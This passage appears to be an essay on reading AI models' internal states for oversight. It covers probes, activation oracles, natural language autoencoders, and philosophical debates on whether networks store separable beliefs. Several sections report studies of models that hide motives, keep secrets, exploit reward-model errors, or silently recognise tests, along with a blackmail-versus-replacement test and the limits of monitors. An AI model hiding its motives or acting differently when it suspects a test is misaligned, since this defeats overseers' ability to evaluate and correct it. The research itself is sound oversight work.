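The capture-the-flag agent could see its world. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, asked whether a language model that only reads about a world keeps track of what is true in it. They tested BART and T5 on two kinds of text. In Alchemy, the text lists the coloured liquids in a row of beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld is a text adventure with rooms, keys and chests. If the player takes a key that was the only thing in a chest, the chest is now empty, although this isn't stated in the text.

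For each beaker or object, a linear probe had to recover its state at the end of the text from the activations at the words that named it. Here are the results for T5, with three baselines:

| | Alchemy: one beaker right | Alchemy: all right | TextWorld: one entity right | TextWorld: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
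| Assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The scores for single beakers are less impressive than they look, because most beakers don't change and a baseline program that ignores every instruction gets 62.7% of them right. The scores for complete states are better evidence, because the baselines almost never get everything right in Alchemy and rarely do in TextWorld. Even so, an overseer who relied on the T5 probe for the contents of all the beakers would be wrong six times out of seven.

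Li and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the models used this information. They took two texts about the same beakers. The first ended with an instruction to empty beaker 1, and the second with an instruction to empty beaker 2. They copied the activations for beaker 2 from the second text into the activations for the first. The result corresponded to both beakers being empty, which neither text described. If the model treats both as empty, its next instruction shouldn't drain, pour or mix either. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% for the first text unaltered and 29% for the second. BART's results were lower but showed the same pattern.

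Later work casts some doubt on how much these models track. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated a model on Alchemy by its predictions instead of its activations and got results contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Adding explicit descriptions of the beakers to the training text also improved the model significantly, which would be surprising if it already had this information in usable form. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts about objects in boxes and found that models tend not to track all the boxes as they read. When asked about one box, they gather the relevant parts of the text and work out the answer, so a thought log of such a model would have no entry for a box until someone asked about it.

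### A square on an Othello board

The best-known intervention of this kind used a network that learned to play Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, square by square. For example, a probe for "there is a black disc on e4" could separate the positions where this was true from those where it was false.

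They then altered the activations so that the probe would read white on e4 instead of black. Suppose that it's Black's turn, e3 is empty and e5 is black. Black can capture the disc on e4 by playing e3, which traps it between two black discs, but only if the disc is white. If the network uses its representation of e4 to choose moves, changing that representation should make it more likely to play e3, even though the game hasn't changed. The network did start to make moves that suited a white disc on e4. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence than the probe alone that the network has an attitude towards the proposition.

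He connects this to a distinction in the philosophy of mind. Some theories hold that an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, and others that it represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. Many philosophers now combine the two ideas. Researchers can meet the criteria of both kinds of theory by using a probe to measure what information a state carries and an intervention to test how the system uses that state.

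Othello is an easy case, though, because its board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and a program can compute the true state from the list of moves.

### Binding names to facts

Training a separate probe for every proposition soon becomes impractical. With 100 people and 50 countries, there are 5,000 propositions of the form "Greg lives in Italy". Feng and colleagues (2024) reduced the work by assembling propositions from parts. As Chalmers describes it, one probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third step tests which name goes with which country. The output is a set of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The overseer needs labels for 150 names and countries, plus a way to test the pairing.

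The pairing test relies on Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that when a model links two items, their activations have similar values in a small set of directions, called the binding subspace. Suppose this subspace has two dimensions and a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in Japan. The values might be (1, 0) for Greg, (0.9, 0.1) for Italy, (0, 1) for Anna and (0.2, 0.8) for Japan. Multiplying corresponding values and adding the products gives Greg a score of 0.9 with Italy and 0.2 with Japan. Anna scores 0.1 with Italy and 0.8 with Japan, so the test pairs Greg with Italy and Anna with Japan.

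*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a different binding subspace and compares it with Feng's. Some of its test texts contradict a stereotype. For instance, a text might imply that the CEO is the person living in Canada, and then state that this person is female. A good reading has to pair "CEO" with "female", even if the model's training text more often paired "CEO" with "male".

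Binding matters to an overseer because a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell such cases apart. It used three language models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and sentences about ordinary actions, such as a doctor treating someone. Each set of four sentences varied who acted and who was mentioned first, so a probe couldn't succeed by relying on word order.

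Linear probes identified who did what almost perfectly from the models' full activations. But some proposed monitors read only a small part of the activations, a "verbalizable workspace" that a tool can translate directly into words. Probes limited to this part did little better than chance, and worse than probes limited to a random part of the same size. A monitor that lists the words in the workspace could therefore report "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing who was deceiving whom, even when the model's full activations contained that information.

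### Forecasts and plans

Overseers would particularly like to read an agent's plans. The labels are easy to get because we can record what the agent goes on to do, and we can then train a probe to predict it from earlier activations. For example, one of the capture-the-flag questions was "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) applied the same idea to OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, decoding predictions about the future from the system's memory.

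A probe may predict an agent's future without detecting a plan. The capture-the-flag agent acted 15 times a second, so the questions concerned events at most 1.3 seconds ahead. An agent running towards a doorway will probably be through it a second later, and a probe could infer this from the agent's position and direction alone. Even a correct long-range prediction could reflect a forecast that the agent doesn't use to choose its moves.

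An intervention could separate the two. If the activations seem to represent a route through the left-hand door, the overseer can change them to represent a route through the right-hand door and see which way the agent goes. If it still goes left, the probe was detecting something the agent doesn't use to choose its route. If it goes right and then takes sensible further steps, the evidence for a plan is much stronger, though a single turn to the right might mean that the overseer changed only the next move.

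### Labels, unused information and goals

Chalmers's main complaint about probes is that someone has to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Causal tracing, which locates a fact in a network by disrupting activations and restoring them, also handles one fact at a time. In a game, labels are easy to get, but an overseer who wants an agent's latent knowledge has none to train on. Propositional probes can cover many more propositions, but someone still has to list them, and the probes can't reveal knowledge outside that list.

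One reply is to train the probe on cases people can check and then use it on cases they can't. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and used it to rank answers to others. The approach works only if the network represents both kinds of case in the same way. An overseer can test that assumption on harder and harder checkable cases, but not on the uncheckable ones, which matter most. Some researchers try to do without labels by searching the activations for a direction that behaves like truth.

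A network may also contain information that it never uses. For example, one unit in the Minetest agent might respond to how dark the frame is, while every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe could use this unit to tell day from night perfectly, but the agent would act exactly the same without it. Whether the agent knows that it's night then depends partly on how we define knowledge. The information in this unit would count as knowledge by Jaderberg and colleagues' standard, but it could never explain anything the agent does.

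Interventions are the usual reply, but they need controls as much as probes do, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction will alter a network's output. Dawlah and colleagues compared their changes with equally large ones in random directions, and with changes that concerned someone who wasn't in the sentence. In two of the three models, pushing the workspace activations towards "the doctor did it" changed which person the model named. But the changes had no more effect than the controls on how the model assigned the roles. Without the controls, an overseer might have concluded that the model uses the workspace to determine who did what.

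Goals are harder to label than beliefs. The state of the game determines whether there is a black disc on e4, but no variable in the game records what the agent wants. Chalmers doubts that probing can extend to goals without an independent source of information about them. For agents that accept goals, the overseer could use the assigned goal as the label, since it is always recorded and varies between runs. But a probe trained this way might detect only which instruction the agent received. It would then fail to distinguish an obedient agent from one that understood its instructions but pursued something else.

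## The case for models that describe activations in words

Each probe answers one question, which someone has to choose in advance. An activation decoder is a language model that takes in activations much as some models take in images. If the decoder were reliable, an overseer could ask it any number of questions in ordinary English without training anything new.

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed training a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. Training examples were hard to find because nobody had a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached. The researchers therefore gave a chat model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saved its activations from the conversation. They trained the decoder on these activations paired with questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", whose answers followed from the instruction.

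### How an oracle takes in an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model it will describe. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one list of activations per token at each layer. Suppose an overseer saves three of these lists from layer 18 while the target processes a film review. The oracle's prompt is then "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one list.

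After the oracle's second layer, the program adds a rescaled copy of each saved list v to the oracle's own activations h at the matching question mark:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For example, with two units, h = (3, 4) has length 5. If v = (0, 2), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle receives the direction of v but not its length, so activations from different layers are on the same scale.

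The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions. Others come from seven classification datasets, reworded as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" In the third kind, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. These examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

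Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets, where the answer never appeared in the text. One group of models gives hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading activations. Another model follows encoded instructions and never reveals them. The oracle scored 59% on this task, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's text.

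In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, although it had never trained on such differences. Its answers helped an auditing program identify the topic of the extra training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as a technique that needed tuning for each case.

The oracles did worse at extracting ordinary facts. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them the text "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for her favourite food and similar details. For the three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The open models got over 80% right when asked such questions directly, so an overseer would have learned far more by asking a cooperative model. Part of the gap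 may arise because a fact can be stored in the weights without showing up in the activations for a name alone.

### Questions nobody thinks to ask

An oracle only gives information that someone thinks to ask for, a weakness the 2019 post found in every method that answers on request. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. An overseer could have asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, but only after guessing that this might be the cause.

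Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found why a model answered English prompts in a foreign language. They used a decoder that describes activations without being given a question. Its descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model wrote anything in it, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

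A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the target. The verbalizer takes one list of activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations from it. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, but anyone can measure how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this as the fraction of variance explained:

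FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose there are just two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always returned the mean would score 0.

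Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarised snippets of text, including what a language model would need to attend to to continue them. The verbalizer learned to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor learned to turn the summaries back into activations, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write the kind that led to better reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. The method also works outside Anthropic, which developed it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an autoencoder for the open model Qwen that reached an FVE of 0.7 with a fifth of the usual number of documents.

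This score doesn't reward readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To check the final versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points, and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

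An autoencoder only partly solves the problem of unasked questions. It describes what is active at one token, so it would reveal nothing about a fact that the model has stored but isn't using. Training rewards descriptions that improve reconstruction, and a detail that matters a great deal to an overseer may improve it very little. Generating descriptions also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the overseer still has to decide where to look.

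### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they could also recognise a test without mentioning it, which researchers call unverbalized evaluation awareness.

Anthropic tests whether Claude will blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run Claude chose not to, and expressed no suspicion of a test in its written reasoning. But one autoencoder description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

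To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives some of the rates:

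| Material | Responses with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Conversations with users of claude.ai | under 1% |

The measure also responded to interventions as expected. It rose when the researchers added a direction associated with testing to Claude's activations and fell when they subtracted that direction. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, although several of the differences were within noise.

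These percentages don't measure how strongly or how often Claude suspected a test. Counting any one of 50 tokens is an arbitrary rule, and on the blackmail test it measured less awareness than Claude openly expressed. The descriptions didn't mention Claude's suspicion even next to the words in which Claude stated it. On SWE-bench, a description counted if it named the benchmark, but a model could recognise a familiar format without concluding that someone is testing it now.

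### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator. An earlier team, which included some of the same researchers, had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training. The study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and hide that it did.

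The investigator was another AI system, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to find the common cause of Haiku's odd habits, which was that Haiku knew of these errors and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, the investigator won 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. In a typical win, it got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description that linked this to known reward-model biases.

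Most investigations still failed, and the successes depended on the choice of layer. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced references to reward models. One trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found. When the investigator could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help. With access to all the training data, the investigator searched mainly the later stages and succeeded less often, and the autoencoder helped.

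### False claims in the descriptions

Descriptions often include false statements about the target's input text. For example, one included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the original texts. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other ways.

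The autoencoder's claims about a text's general theme were true more often than its claims about names or quotations. Its false claims were usually still related to the subject. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

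Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for repeated themes. In one case, Claude had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions at the token where it gave this answer referred to deception, which might alarm an overseer who read only those. Descriptions at earlier tokens didn't, and they suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate technique, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, supported their account of where 491 came from.

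An overseer can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but has nothing similar for checking a claim about the model's reasoning. Claims about the model's reasoning may have a different pattern of errors.

### Reading or guessing

The main objection to activation decoders is that their descriptions may be guesses. A decoder is a capable language model, and activations carry a lot of information about the text that produced them. The decoder could infer roughly what text the target model was processing, then write a plausible description of what a model would be computing at that point. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

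A question makes it easier for an oracle to guess. If an overseer asks whether the target model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activations contain. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks. An autoencoder isn't given a question, so a specific statement in its output is better evidence of what the activations contain.

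One control is to ask for something the text doesn't contain. In the secret-word test, reconstructing the text can only lead to a wrong answer. Without the activations, the oracle's input is the same for every secret word, so with 20 possible words it can't be right more than 5% of the time. Oracles do much better than that, so they must get the word from the activations.

Another control is to change a description and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Given the first line of a couplet, about grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". A description of its activations at the end of the first line already contained "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description's rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. The couplet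 then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

This edit could have worked merely by making Claude more likely to write about mice, so the researchers also tested an edit that didn't name the desired output. When they told Claude in a prompt that even numbers earn a reward and a user asked for an odd number, Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers more common, and a random change to the activations had less effect. This is stronger evidence that the description captured something Claude was using, although the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

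These controls don't settle the evaluation-awareness results, because in those cases the text itself contains clues that it is a test. A contrived blackmail story looks like a test to any reader, including a decoder that has partly reconstructed it. Making a prompt more realistic removes clues for the decoder as well as for Claude. Changing Claude's activations directly is a better check, but if researchers add a direction associated with testing, a decoder might mention tests whether or not Claude uses that direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions because it receives only one activation, not the whole conversation, but they call this speculation.

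### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

Oracles usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it, so an overseer needs to know which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. It tests four oracles on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 trials per method.

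One method is to ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale of 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question 20 times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common answer comes up. If the overseer has a list of possible answers, a third is to compare the probabilities that the oracle assigns to them. The table gives each method's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones:

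| Target | Right in free text | Right when choosing from the list | AUC: stated number | AUC: agreement over 20 answers | AUC: choosing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time but was right in only 22% of trials, so its stated confidence is useless. Agreement among its repeated answers is much more informative. With only five known secret words, researchers can adjust the randomness of those answers so that 80% agreement means roughly an 80% chance of being right.

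Choosing from a list works best because most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", not other words on the list. Oracles, like the language models that Gekhman and colleagues studied, can rank the right answer highly without producing it. But an overseer looking for an unknown motive has no list to choose from and no known cases for tuning. Torrielli and colleagues also cite Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), who tried oracles on safety tasks and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

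### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations can make it worse at reading that model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, then trained an oracle on each version. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a version with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a version with the same secret.

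A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations well above chance, even though the oracle often failed to write it. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in a band of middle layers, the probability of the right word partly recovered. When they gave the oracle trained on "leaf" a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon".

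The oracle probably learned to disregard traces of the secret because they were present throughout its training but almost never relevant to the right answer. An autoencoder could develop a similar gap, because its reconstructor can learn to supply whatever all the activations share, even if the description omits it. But the autoencoder in the auditing test could still reveal the misaligned Haiku's motive, even though it started as a copy of that model. Bersia and Gaintseva's result comes from a single small model, and the effect was weaker for versions that refused to discuss their secret. Even so, an overseer would be wise to compare several decoders with different training.

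### A model that recognises tests silently

A secret word is the same in every conversation, but whether a model recognises a test depends on the prompt. To make this recognition checkable case by case, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model used the symbol on 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions in one exam benchmark and in 14.8% of real users' conversations. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the rate was 5%, but it rose to 94% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation and fell to zero when it stated that this wasn't one.

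The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built their tools on the original Qwen, so the tools had no information about what the symbol meant. These are the best results for each method, as median AUCs over four sets of prompts:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into single words | 71.7% |
| Linear probe | 66.1% |
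| Activation oracle | 63.2% |
| The same oracle with its special training switched off | 36.2% |

None of these is good enough to rely on, and each of the top three is the best of at least ten variants. The last row suggests the oracle's training contributed little. An AUC of 36.2% means the scores tend to rank examples in the wrong order, and reversing them would give 63.8%, slightly better than the trained oracle. But an overseer would need labelled examples to know to reverse them.

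Timing may explain part of the failure. The best readings came from just before the model started to reason, and the model may recognise some tests only later. But readings from later in the reasoning were generally no better. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test a natural language autoencoder, so their result doesn't contradict the findings about Claude. It does show how hard the task is, even when the model relies on fairly obvious clues.

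### What can be put into words

The Jacobian Lens comes from *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. It converts an activation into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, using the average effect that small changes in a layer's activations have on the network's later computation. It needs no trained decoder. In theories of the human mind, a global workspace is a limited store whose contents are available to many processes. Gurnee and colleagues place the representations that can be put into words in the middle and later layers. Donnelly and colleagues took these to be layers 24 to 58 of Qwen's 64.

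If only some representations can be put into words, a list of words could leave out something important, such as who did what to whom in Dawlah and colleagues' experiments. Oracles and autoencoders take in the full activations, so their descriptions may include more. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether autoencoders would detect everything that matters for safety. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other techniques can find it in the network.

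All of these decoders also start as copies of the model they describe, which works only if that model can use language. A copy of the Minetest agent could output only moves, so an overseer would have to train a separate language model on the agent's activations, with answers taken from the game's records. The overseer would again need to know in advance which facts to label.

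## The case that networks hold no separate propositions to query

Probes and activation decoders assume that a network can hold "there is a pickaxe in the inventory" separately from everything else it has learned. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this. If they are right, better probes won't help, because the network doesn't contain what the overseer is looking for.

### One belief at a time

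*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) starts from how people ordinarily talk about belief. It makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. It also makes sense to ask which belief led someone to a conclusion. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that one of them is the fact he actually used.

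Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumptions that beliefs are separate states, that each has a meaning, that people can gain or lose them individually, and that each can have effects on its own. A knowledge base fits this description. An overseer can delete one statement without changing the others, and a proof lists every statement it uses.

To show that a neural network may not store propositions separately, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 weights and five biases. Each sentence is a pattern of ones and zeros, and the patterns for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight ones, so most of the weights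 that produce one answer also help produce the other. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of a particular sentence played a part in a particular answer.

They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The extra sentence would add one line to a knowledge base, but Networks A and B differed in many places, and no part of B corresponded to that sentence. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sentences can also differ everywhere if they start from different random weights.

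Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. They didn't claim that human memory does work this way. We already know that an AI system is a neural network, but their argument still may not apply to it. They limited the argument to networks that are themselves the right description of how a system thinks, rather than machinery that implements a more orderly system, and a trained network might have a more orderly description too.

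### Separate facts in shared weights

One reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that a belief is a pattern of activation, such as the values of Network A's four hidden units when it receives "Dogs have fur". They answer that someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, while a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. Another reply, close to Chalmers's view that weights encode lasting beliefs, is that a belief is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so Clouseau's belief about the hotel could not be active while his belief about the train stays idle.

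Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks the argument fails here. Something can be a separate cause at one level of description without being a separate part at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single cause although it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is imperfect because biochemists had already traced the disease to one changed amino acid in haemoglobin. Ramsey and colleagues themselves discuss a better one. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody looking at the memory could locate it, and yet the program can delete that sentence and leave the rest intact.

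The same thing can happen in weights. Take a unit with two inputs that gives each item a score for whether it stacks. A pickaxe produces the inputs (1, 1) and a stone produces (1, −1). With weights of −1 and −3:

- pickaxe: (−1 × 1) + (−3 × 1) = −4, so it doesn't stack
- stone: (−1 × 1) + (−3 × −1) = 2, so it stacks

Both weights contribute to both facts. Adding 2 to each weight makes them 1 and −1. The pickaxe's score becomes 0, so the unit no longer has any information about pickaxes, but the stone's score is still 2. We have removed one fact by itself, although neither weight stored only that fact. The removal works perfectly only because the two input patterns are at right angles, meaning that their dot product (multiply matching numbers, then add) is zero. The overlapping patterns in Network A would be much harder to separate.

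In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel describe a network they built as a counterexample to the original argument. Egan reports that a single representation can be added to or removed from this network, even though the representation is spread across it. A defender of the argument could reply that anything that acts separately isn't really distributed. In that case, showing that a network's facts share weights isn't enough to show that the network is distributed.

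Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden system of separate encodings would seriously undermine their argument, but said it was up to critics to show that one was likely. Egan also points out that even people's beliefs don't come and go strictly one at a time. For example, someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets that nobody can call them. A fairer test is whether we can change a fact and its closest consequences without disturbing unrelated facts. Whether this is possible in a large trained network has to be determined by experiment.

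### Propositions with parts

Even if a network's facts are separable, they may not have parts that an overseer can read. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P, so a single rule handles every such case. The other is a network in which a unit labelled "A and B" excites a unit labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader, and changing them would not change what the network does. No part of the unit for "A and B" stands for A, and the network needs another connection to infer C from "C and D".

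Replacing each unit with a pattern over many units doesn't solve this. The pattern for "A and B" then has parts, but those parts don't have to mean anything.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the stone is above the lava can also think that the lava is above the stone. Systems whose representations have reusable parts get this ability automatically. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a network at the level of thought, although a network could be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs.

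Reusable parts would let an overseer query a network with far less work. Propositional probes depend on these parts because they decode names and countries separately, then match each name to its country.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) showed how a network could combine parts into a structure. In this method, each thing and each role it can play has its own list of numbers. To put a thing in a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds together the results for all the thing-role pairs in the structure.

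For example, let stone be (3, 1) and lava (1, 2), and let the role "above" be (1, 1) and the role "below" (1, −1). Four units can then represent "the stone is above the lava":

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone × above | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lava × below | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

We can find what is above by multiplying the sums by the numbers for "above", adding within each pair of units, and dividing by 2. This gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the numbers for stone. Using the numbers for "below" instead gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the numbers for lava. If we swap the stone and the lava, the sums become 4, −2, 3 and 1, so the network can tell the two situations apart even though every unit helps represent both the stone and the lava.

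In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) cite other attempts to build structure into networks and argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that supporters of neural networks reject structured representations. But Fodor and Pylyshyn require a complex expression to literally contain its parts, and the numbers for stone, 3 and 1, don't appear side by side anywhere in 4, 2, 3, −1. *Systematicity redux* sets out Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma: a network that can't explain why thought is systematic fails as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of thought isn't an alternative to a language of thought.

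This dilemma matters a great deal to a theory of the human mind but much less to an overseer, who can query the network as long as the parts can be recovered. It matters more that Smolensky's construction shows only that a network *can* combine parts this way, not that training produces anything similar. The binding subspace that Feng and Steinhardt found suggests that some language models use a related scheme, at least for simple pairings in a text.

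### More features than dimensions

Superposition makes it harder to read even single concepts. Suppose a network has only two units but needs to represent three features: lava, water and trees. Two units define a plane, and the best way to spread three directions across a plane is to put them 120 degrees apart:

- lava: (1, 0)
- water: (−0.5, 0.87)
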